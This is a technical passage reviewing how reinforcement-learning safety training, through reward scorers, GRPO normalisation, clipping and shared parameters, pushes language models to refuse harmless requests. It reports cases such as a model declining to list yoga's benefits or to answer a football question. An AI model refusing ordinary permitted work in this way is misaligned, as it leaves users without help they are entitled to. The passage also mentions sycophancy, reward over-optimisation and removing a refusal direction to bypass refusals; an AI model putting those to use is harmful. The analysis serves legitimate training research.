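The covariance on top is positive if useful responses tend to have higher rewards, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. When $\beta$ is large, the policy has moved only a little, as it has at the start of training, and the expression is approximately

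$$
\frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(u,r).
$$

Because covariance and correlation have the same sign, to this first approximation average utility falls at the start of training only if utility and the safety score are negatively correlated among the reference model's responses.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove both results for any measurable behaviour and apply them to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. To test the prediction, they took questions containing a user's false belief, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score.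 As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This supports the general mechanism, although they did not measure refusals in that experiment.

For a yes-or-no measure of utility, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average scores of useful and useless responses, where $p$ is the share of useful responses. If a model almost never refuses and nearly all its other answers are useful, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so training puts little pressure on it at first.

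The condition covers only the start of training, which can be misleading, as the worked example shows. Before training, the useless responses include both refusals and harmful answers, and their average graded score is about 0.77. Useful answers average 0.95, so the correlation is positive and utility initially rises. As $\beta$ falls, the share of useful answers peaks at about 87% near $\beta = 0.37$. By then most of the harmful answers have gone, the remaining useless responses are mainly refusals, which score 0.999, and the correlation turns negative. A developer who checked utility early in such a run would see an improvement. On a harmless prompt that never produces a harmful answer, the correlation is negative from the beginning.

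Shapira and colleagues describe a similar reversal. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest rewards, so a few exceptional responses can outweigh the averages. The outcome eventually depends on which kind of response can earn the highest reward.

### A mirror-image result from capability training

In research published by Amazon, Cho and colleagues ask, conversely, whether training for capability alone makes a model less safe. They study rewards that a program can assign by checking the answer, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Their proof contains the covariance formula above, with safety in place of utility and task success in place of the safety score. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and training leaves average safety unchanged. By the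 same argument, if utility is independent of the safety score, a safety-only reward leaves average utility unchanged.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Across five sets of harmful prompts, models trained on mathematics or code scored an average of 0.019 points lower than their starting models on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Models trained to imitate worked solutions scored 0.83 points higher.

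Some individual models changed more than the average, in both directions. On the largest prompt set, the rate of harmful responses fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for one seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Under exact independence, neither rate would have changed.

Usefulness is much less likely to be independent of the reward when the reward is a safety score, because refusing affects both. A refusal is almost certain to be safe, and on a legitimate request it is almost certain to be useless. This links safety to usefulness even though a model's success at algebra has no obvious connection with whether it would help someone build a weapon. Safety scores and usefulness could be independent only if useful and useless responses had the same distribution of safety scores.

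Cho and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the change in safety that does not assume independence. The limit depends on how far the trained policy has moved from the reference model. They trained with KL weights of 0.0001 and 0.001, which are so small that the optimal policy for a problem gives almost only correct answers. If the reference model solved the problem half the time, the limit is 1, which does not rule out any change, since safety is a probability between 0 and 1.

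Another gap in the theory matters more for over-refusal: it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. In the theory, a mathematics reward gives no score to responses to harmful prompts, so the optimal policy on those prompts is the reference model. By the same reasoning, training only on harmful prompts would leave a model's answers to harmless prompts unchanged, but in the early TARS runs refusals spread to harmless prompts.

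### How scorers come to favour refusals

Some scorers penalise an answer because the request looks dangerous. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) measures how often this would be a mistake. Its dataset matches prompts with the answers that seven models gave, 41,944 pairs in all. Even when a prompt was labelled malicious, the answer was safe in at least 93% of cases, so a reward based on the prompt's label would penalise many safe answers. Guard models trained on these pairs scored up to 0.885 out of 1 on a measure of detection accuracy when given the response, but only 0.05 to 0.51 when given the prompt alone.

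*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately builds such a reward for models that take both images and text. The reward depends on each training example's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. For ambiguous examples, a refusal earns 2.0 and any other response earns 0.5, whatever the image shows. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this difference of 1.5 would multiply the ratio of refusals to answers by more than three million. A second version of the reward removes the incentive to refuse ambiguous examples by giving −0.2 for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer.

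The StrongREJECT scale has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its instructions are written on the assumption that the request is malicious, so all assistance counts as harm, and a perfect answer to a harmless request would get the worst grade. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, avoids this by asking the scorer only about the response, for instance whether it declines or gives practical help with a harmful request. The scorer still sees the request as context but does not rate how harmful it is. Han argues that a reward based on the prompt would push the model towards refusing everything.

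Human raters can also create the correlation. *Constitutional AI* traces the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier assistant to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues also dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally. This would have removed most pairs of equally harmless responses, leaving the preference model few examples from which to learn that a refusal and a careful answer can be equally safe.

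Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on the same data and tested them on pairs of responses to XSTest prompts, one a refusal and the other an answer. Models trained only on harmlessness comparisons almost always scored the refusal higher, whether or not the request was harmful. They chose correctly in 98.7% of the pairs where refusing was right, but in only 5.8% of those where answering was right. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were correct in 86.1% and 63.9% of these pairs, respectively. The figures don't measure how far apart the two scores were, but with a weak KL penalty even a small difference can determine which response the policy learns to give.

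The researchers then switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points where answering was right and fell by about as much where refusing was right. This suggests that the models had learned a general preference for refusing but little about when a refusal was appropriate.

General-purpose reward models can also undervalue careful answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares the scores of six such models, including a GPT-4o judge, with the reactions of 480 people who were asked to adopt a benign or malicious motive. Among responses that stopped short of full compliance, people minded partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable details, the least. The reward models often ranked it lowest, and several ranked a flat refusal highest when the stated motive was malicious.

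Refusal wording can raise a response's safety score even when the response isn't a refusal. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judge models pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. Neither response was safer, but nine judges favoured the apologetic version, GPT-4 Turbo by a net 97% of comparisons. One judge was almost neutral and one favoured the version without the apology. The effect was much smaller, at most 15 percentage points, when the judges compared responses from different models, which is closer to ordinary use.

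Better instructions for the judge may help. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training reward models, tells its judge that "refusing is not automatically safer" and that refusing a harmless request is a real failure. It also tells the judge to assess what a response delivers and disregard its tone. However, instructions do not guarantee sound judgments. The judge in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, for example, ranked a refusal above two attempts to answer a harmless request.

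A threshold like the one in TARS can protect useful answers by turning small differences in score into ties. In the worked example, it would raise the useful answer from 0.95 to 1, level with the refusal. But refusals nearly always fall on the safe side of a threshold, while useful answers on sensitive subjects sometimes fall on the unsafe side and score lower. The Qwen Team's guard reward makes this more likely because it treats "controversial" answers as unsafe. Flattening the scale also discards information. Han found that a step-shaped correction to the scores can give different responses identical values, which removes the comparison within a group of rollouts. Han therefore left the main reward uncorrected.

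### Reward over-optimisation

Safety-only training is related to the broader problem of reward over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps gaining reward from an imperfect scorer while its real quality stalls or declines. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training other reward models to imitate it. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. The share of useful answers in the worked example similarly rises from 85% to 87% before collapsing.

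Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data to this picture. They derive an upper limit on the real improvement of roughly

$$
\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},
$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the scorer, $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ measures how much true quality varies. They tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. Real improvement therefore grows very slowly with more data, and letting the policy drift much further than $\log(pM)$ risks over-optimisation.

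Aouad and colleagues assume that the comparisons reflect the quality developers ultimately want, so the scorer's errors come from having too few comparisons. More data would not fix a safety-only reward in the same way, because comparisons of harm contain no direct information about usefulness.

A limit on drift also gives less protection than it seems to, because a model that already refuses sometimes doesn't have to change much to refuse always. If a share $q$ of its responses to a prompt are refusals, always refusing that prompt requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$, which is 2.3 in the worked example. Having 10,000 relevant comparisons would suggest a drift allowance of around 9, which is enough to reach total refusal even for a model that initially refused about once in 8,000 responses.

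## How group normalisation and clipping shape each update

The formula for the best policy shows where training would end if the policy could assign any probabilities to responses. A real run moves toward that point in many small updates, which GRPO computes from advantages rather than directly from the scores. Advantages keep the order and relative spacing of the scores within a group but discard their average and the absolute size of the gaps between them, so a serious difference in harm can produce the same update as a trivial one.

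### Three groups of eight rollouts

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for each of three prompts. The first two prompts are harmful and have a binary scorer, while the third is harmless and has a graded scorer.

| Rollouts | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight harmful answers | all 0 | 0 | all 0 |
| Two refusals, six harmful answers | 1 and 0 | 0.433 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
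| Two refusals, six useful answers | 0.999 and 0.970 | 0.0126 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

The eight harmful answers teach the policy nothing, although this is the prompt on which it most needs correction.

When a group contains two refusals and six harmful answers, training makes the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely, as the developer intended.

In the last group all eight responses are safe, and the gap of 0.029 may arise only because the useful answers mention a risky subject. Yet the advantages are identical to those in the mixed group, so training pushes the policy away from useful answers as strongly as it did from harmful ones.

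### Why the size of the gap disappears

Multiplying every reward in a group by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ changes nothing, because both cancel:

$$
\frac{(a r_i+b)-\operatorname{mean}(a r+b)}{\operatorname{std}(a r+b)}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.
$$

If a group contains only two different scores, and $k$ of its $G$ rollouts have the higher one, the advantages are

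$$
A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.
$$

Neither expression contains the scores, so the advantages depend only on how many rollouts there are of each kind. The rarer kind gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. A single refusal that narrowly outscores seven useful answers gets +2.65, and a single useful answer that seven refusals narrowly outscore gets −2.65.

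Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this seldom restores the lost information. In the all-safe group, a constant of 0.0001 would lower the refusals' advantage only from 1.73 to 1.72.

Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged, which gives the same balance as keeping the original rewards and multiplying $\beta$ by the standard deviation. In the all-safe group, *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like one of about 0.0005. By the formula for the best policy, a reward lead of 0.029 roughly doubles the ratio of refusals to useful answers when $\beta$ is 0.04, but multiplies it by about $10^{25}$ when $\beta$ is 0.0005. The standard deviation changes with the mix of responses, but with two score levels it never exceeds half the gap between them,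 so the effective penalty stays very weak.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in mathematics training as a difficulty bias. When the model gets a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the rewards have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives the question extra weight. The paper's corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Refusals in the all-safe group would then have an advantage of +0.022 and useful answers −0.007, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 in the mixed group. The trivial gap in the all-safe group would therefore have about one thirty-fourth the weight of the serious gap in the mixed group.

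Dr. GRPO's correction helps most when a batch contains both large and small reward gaps. Many of these projects use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. If nearly every group had only small reward gaps, as could happen late in safety training, AdamW would largely restore the scale that Dr. GRPO had removed.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, object that a group mean hides how a rollout compares with each of its peers. They average the reward differences between a rollout and every other rollout in its group, giving each difference more weight the more probable the rollout is relative to that peer. Without the weights, the differences would sum to $G$ times the rollout's distance from the mean, so only the weights distinguish this method from subtracting the mean. The weights depend on the probability of the whole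 response, which is usually much higher for a short response than a long one. In safety training, the method would therefore probably concentrate its updates on short refusals, raising or lowering their probability depending on how they scored. It preserves the size of the reward gaps unless the developer applies the optional final normalisation step.

The cancellation follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any GRPO run that divides by the standard deviation. Its effect on refusals is an inference, since Liu and colleagues tested their correction on mathematics, and Yuan and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics and question answering.

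### When a group contains no safe answer

The group of eight harmful answers illustrates a failure that Chen and colleagues, who ran the GRPO baselines described earlier, call advantage collapse. They prove that if a policy responds safely to a prompt with probability $p$, and the rollouts are independent, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both safe and unsafe responses with probability

$$
P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.
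$$

The subtracted terms are the chances that all the rollouts are safe and that all are unsafe. The table gives the result for the group sizes used in *InvThink* (4), TARS (8), *DeepSeek-R1* (16), and *DeepSeekMath* (64).

| Chance of a safe response | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | almost 1 |
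| 1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The formula is symmetric, so mixed groups are equally rare for a prompt the policy handles safely 99% of the time and one it handles safely 1% of the time. At 99%, the lack of a training signal matters little for safety. With a binary scorer, it also protects useful answers, because an all-safe group creates no pressure to refuse. At 1%, the policy stays unsafe because it almost never produces a safe response to reinforce.

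In a preliminary study with harmful prompts and a binary safety reward, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. If every prompt had the same probability $p$ of a safe response, $p$ would be about 8%. More likely, the model was almost always unsafe on some prompts and much safer on others.

A graded scorer breaks the ties, but it doesn't guarantee that each update makes the model safer. If seven harmful answers score 0.10 and an eighth scores 0.12, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues point out that unsafe responses can get positive advantages in this way. These updates might gradually make answers safer, or they might reinforce a kind of harm that the scorer underrates.

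Developers can also leave uniform groups out of the batch. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. The system discards any prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. In mathematics training, this raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change in the paper. In safety training, it would avoid wasting computation, but it would also exclude each of the hardest harmful prompts until the model produced at least one safe response to it.

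Chen and colleagues tested three GRPO variants that address advantage collapse (NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO) on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The variants' harmful response rates on HarmBench ranged from 27.1% to 28.7%, compared with 27.7% for standard GRPO. Over-refusal on XSTest was 1.6% with GDPO, 2.4% with the other two and 2.0% with standard GRPO, so each variant differed from standard GRPO by one prompt in 250. This direct evidence on refusals suggests that changing how GRPO computes advantages doesn't necessarily make much difference. However, standard GRPO produced little over-refusal, so the experiment was a poor test of whether such changes can prevent collapse.

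### An entropy bonus without a safety signal

Some recipes add an entropy bonus to the objective. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and it is higher when many responses are about equally likely. The bonus is meant to keep the policy trying new responses. Chen and colleagues prove that it can have a different effect when every response within reach is unsafe and gets the same reward. The advantages are then zero, leaving only the KL penalty, with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, and the entropy bonus, with weight $\lambda_H$:

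$$
\lambda_{\text{KL}}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-(\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H)\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y).
$$

Maximising this over policies whose probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')^{\alpha}},
\qquad
\alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}.
$$

When both weights are positive, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so raising probabilities to the power $\alpha$ brings them closer together. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, which makes $\alpha$ one half. If the reference model gives three harmful answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the best policy gives them about 70%, 22% and 7%, which makes it more varied but no safer. In their training runs, unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed common but became more diverse in meaning.

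The theorem depends on the assumption that no safe response is within reach. If the answer that began at 1% had been a refusal, flattening would have made it seven times as common, and the chance of a mixed group of eight would have risen from 8% to 46%. In a realistic set of responses, the result would depend on the number of distinct safe and unsafe responses, because flattening favours whichever kind has more.

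These experiments also use an unusually high KL weight of 1, which is 25 times the one in *DeepSeekMath* and 1,000 times the one in TARS. This strong penalty may partly explain why standard GRPO changed safety and refusals so little in some of the models. The results show that GRPO can fail to teach safety as well as overshoot it, but they don't show how much of the failure comes from group normalisation. Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Beacon, which includes safe example answers for the policy to imitate on harmful prompts.

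### Averaging over response length

GRPO averages each rollout's contribution over its tokens, so a token's weight in the update is the rollout's advantage divided by the rollout's length in tokens, $A_i/T_i$. Under the binary scorer in the earlier shopkeeper example, the refusals and the useful list of warning signs all had an advantage of +0.58. If a refusal has 40 tokens and the list has 400, each token of the refusal gets a weight of 0.0144 and each token of the list gets 0.0014.

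Both responses have the same total weight, but the opening tokens matter most because they largely determine whether a response will be a refusal. The opening of the refusal gets ten times as much weight as the opening of the list. Under the formula for the best policy, responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, but length averaging can shift the policy towards short refusals even when the rewards are tied.

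When useful answers have negative advantages, length averaging reduces the push against each of their tokens. In the all-safe group, each token of a 400-token answer gets −0.0014, while each token of a 40-token refusal gets +0.043. Removing the averaging would strengthen the push against useful answers relative to the push towards refusals. Correcting the length bias may therefore help little if the scorer still prefers refusals.

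Liu and colleagues identified this bias in mathematics training. It favours short responses when the answer is correct and long ones when it is wrong, because a long incorrect response spreads its penalty over more tokens. Dr. GRPO removes the bias by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of the length of each response. To test this change, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from the MATH dataset with both algorithms. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, they grew less and incorrect responses were much shorter, with similar accuracy. They found the same pattern in a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

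Switching to PPO doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues write PPO's objective without dividing by length, but all five open-source implementations they examined do divide by it. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* does too. Safety researchers still use the length-averaged form. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on the safety of reasoning models, gives it as the standard GRPO objective, as do Chen and colleagues.

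*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation of the bias. In its experiments, a simpler method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone. But the bias doesn't explain every effect of training on good or bad examples. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only positive samples with training on only negative samples, and the performance differences remained after the researchers switched to the corrected version of GRPO.

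*DAPO* makes a different correction, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token has the same weight whichever response contains it. The aim was to penalise gibberish and repetition in long responses more effectively. The change raised the AIME score only from 41 to 42, though the paper reports that it also made training more stable.

None of these experiments measured refusals. In the early TARS runs, responses became shorter while the reward stayed near its maximum. This fits the prediction, but a scorer that accepts any harmless response could have caused it without a length bias. The bias should be weaker in models that write out their reasoning, because the reasoning counts towards the length. In the TARS football example, the two models' reasoning differed in length by much less than the factor of ten assumed above.

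### Clipping limits speed, not distance

The usual clip of 0.2 applies afresh to each batch of rollouts, so increases of 20% can compound. If the opening of a refusal starts at a probability of 1% and rises by the full 20% each time, its probability after $n$ updates is $0.01\times1.2^n$. It reaches 90% after

$$
n=\frac{\log 90}{\log 1.2}\approx 25
$$

updates. Chen and colleagues trained their models for 4,500 steps, so 25 updates would be a small part of such a run.

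Actual growth could be slower, because a refusal that makes up 1% of responses appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, so most early groups for a given prompt would do nothing to strengthen it. Growth could also be faster, because the clip only removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit. One large step can still carry it past, and so can updates to other tokens that depend on the same parameters.

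Clipping has no effect if training takes only one gradient step per batch of rollouts. The current policy is then identical to the policy that generated the rollouts when the optimiser computes the gradient, so the ratio is exactly 1. Chen and colleagues describe their Beacon algorithm this way. The system in *DAPO*, by contrast, takes 16 gradient steps per batch, so the ratio can move away from 1.

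Only the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in total from the reference model. Raising an opening token's probability from 1% to 90%, with the alternatives shrinking in proportion, produces a KL divergence of about 3.8 at that position. The resulting penalty is 0.15 at a $\beta$ of 0.04 and less than 0.004 at a $\beta$ of 0.001, and averaging over the length of the response reduces it further. By comparison, the refusals in the all-safe group have an advantage of 1.73.

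### Why the upper clip holds back rare tokens

The clip limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the permitted increase is proportional to the old probability. *DAPO* gives the example of a clip of 0.2, which lets a token at 1% rise only to 1.2% but sets a ceiling of 108% for a token at 90%. The upper limit has no effect on tokens above about 83%, because their ceiling exceeds 100%. In the paper's runs, the tokens that hit the limit had an average probability below 20%.

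The researchers found that entropy fell quickly under standard GRPO, until some groups contained nearly identical responses, a problem known as entropy collapse. They raised the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower clip at 0.2, because loosening the lower clip could drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Entropy stayed higher, and the AIME score rose from 36 to 38. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports that a higher upper clip helped preserve entropy.

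For refusals, the upper clip should favour whichever behaviour is already common. When a model rarely refuses, the refusal opening is a rare token, so the clip slows its growth. Once the model refuses most of the time, the refusal opening can rise towards 100% without hitting the limit, while the clip slows the return of rare openings that lead to useful answers. With the clip raised to 0.28, the refusal opening would climb from 1% to 90% in about 19 updates instead of 25, but useful openings would also recover faster. These are inferences from the formula, since the experiments in *DAPO* and *Scaling Up RL* trained models for reasoning, not safety.

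### Can clipping strengthen a habit without a useful reward?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Rewards* that clipping can amplify behaviour that was already common before training, as well as slow rare behaviour down. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which they argue amplified behaviours such as reasoning in code without running it. That behaviour grew from 65% of responses to more than 90%. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

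If this explanation is right, errors in a safety scorer might not cancel out. A model that already refused most requests on some topic could learn to refuse more of them even if its responses on that topic were scored at random.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is disputed. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without the clip. Performance often improved without the clip and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The clip affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in these runs. A distilled Llama model also improved on random rewards, which suggests that the gains are not limited to Qwen.

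Chen, Li and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because with random rewards the ordinary signal averages out over time, while a small bias that always points the same way could accumulate.

Other researchers dispute different parts of the account. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance unchanged under methods without clipping or group normalisation, and they attribute the unexpected changes under PPO and GRPO to such techniques. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to memorised answers that training reactivates. It is therefore unsafe to assume that clipping alone could teach a model to refuse.

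### How clipping changes the variety of responses

The evidence that clipping affects entropy is much stronger. Chen, Li and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily under random rewards with the clip and rose without it. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the upper clip, which limits increases, lowers entropy, while the lower clip, which limits decreases, raises it. With random rewards and both clips set to 0.2, the upper clip had the larger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. It also fell when the objective included a KL penalty.

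This result depends on language models making one token far more likely than any other at most positions in a response. Park and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a single token at least 70% of the probability at 88% of positions before training, and at 97% of positions after 360 steps. At such positions, the upper clip stops rare tokens from becoming more likely but still lets the dominant token do so. The lower clip keeps rare tokens from disappearing. Clipping had no such effect in a model with random initial weights, whose probabilities were nearly uniform.

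Park and colleagues' proofs use a simplified model of training, so they also tested clipping on a real Qwen model. They copied the model after its first update and gave each copy the same second update with different clip settings. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are small, but a training run repeats them many times.

In a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with correct rewards, removing the upper clip raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. Average accuracy per attempt barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%, so the extra variety in its answers helped the model find more solutions without making it more reliable. Removing the lower clip reduced both figures.

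Entropy collapse also has causes other than clipping. Park and colleagues found that entropy fell under correct rewards even without the upper clip, because training suppresses wrong lines of reasoning. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also attributes the collapse to GRPO giving every token in a rollout the same advantage, which spreads a positive update over many tokens that had little to do with the result. Training without any clip can be unstable. In one unclipped run by Chen, Li and colleagues, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, later versions whose entropy exploded, and another version in which a higher upper clip was not enough on its own.

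Loss of variety could make a refusal habit hard to reverse. Once only 1% of responses to a prompt are useful, about 92% of groups of eight contain no useful answer. A developer who added a helpfulness reward then would have few useful answers to reinforce. None of these entropy studies measured refusals. The closest evidence is the TARS experiment with a heavier warm-up, but any loss of variety there came before reinforcement learning began, so clipping cannot have caused it.

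## How refusal spreads to harmless requests

In the early TARS runs, a model trained only on harmful prompts also began refusing harmless ones. This can happen because a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes refusal more likely on one prompt can also make it more likely on another.

Suppose the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ and the rollout has advantage $A$. Ignoring the clip and the KL penalty, a small training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, where the gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest. The log-probability of a refusal $z$ to a different prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

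$$
\Delta\log\pi(z\mid x')\approx \eta A\;\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).
$$

If $y$ is also a refusal and the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding the refusal to $x$ strengthens the refusal to $x'$. If the gradients are at right angles, the reward has no effect on the refusal to $x'$.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated gradient similarity while training models to imitate safe answers. The training data contained 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Throughout training, the gradients for harmful prompts stayed similar to those for harmless prompts that look harmful, and refusal rates on both rose together. Even a question about how hurricanes form had a refusal probability of about 10% in the early and middle stages, although the model still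 answered such questions normally.

The researchers then added a preliminary stage that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. Over-refusal after safety training fell, which supports the idea that the similarity between these representations was causing the spread. But the added stage used the safe prompts from XSTest, so an improvement on that benchmark is weak evidence of a general effect.

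Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the features that make refusal spread from one prompt to another. A request for help making a fake testimonial video has a harmful intention but also harmless elements, such as making a video and asking for help. When training links such elements to refusal, the researchers call them refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intention from each training prompt and keep the rest. A model trained only on harmful prompts paired with refusals then refused 100% of the edited prompts, compared with about 4% before training.

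They also ran reinforcement learning, using PPO with a KL penalty and a rule-based check for harmful responses. They started from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B that complied with most harmful requests. The training data mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones, which were either ordinary instructions or prompts matched to the refusal triggers. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the last row shows compliance with harmful requests.

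| Test | Before training | Imitation, ordinary prompts | PPO, ordinary prompts | PPO, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | 10 | 96 | 67 | 18 |
| Koala, everyday requests | 5 | 57.2 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| SQL programming | 0.8 | 99.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0 | 95.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorry-Bench, harmful requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

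With PPO and ordinary prompts, the model came to refuse most harmless requests that look dangerous, but very few about mathematics or programming. Imitation training led it to refuse almost every kind of request. Under reinforcement learning, refusal therefore seems to spread to requests that resemble harmful ones, and a developer who tests only everyday requests could miss it. Matched prompts reduced over-refusal substantially, but the model also answered more of the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they missed refusals in unusual wording and counted harmless evasions as compliance.

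### A direction for refusal

Research on models' internals offers one explanation for why refusal transfers so easily. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at different layers and token positions and kept the difference that best controlled refusal.

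In each of 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, removing a single direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model that had listed the health benefits of yoga now declined to, saying that yoga could be dangerous. If many prompts lead to refusal through the same direction, training that strengthens this direction for harmful prompts could easily strengthen it for harmless ones too.

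Later work found a more complicated structure. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm, at the end of the user's instruction, from one for refusing, at the tokens just after it. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) also describes recognising harm and refusing as apparently separable. If so, a model could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The TARS model did something similar when it refused a question about football after its reasoning had covered the question's innocent meanings.

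Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, in nearly the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

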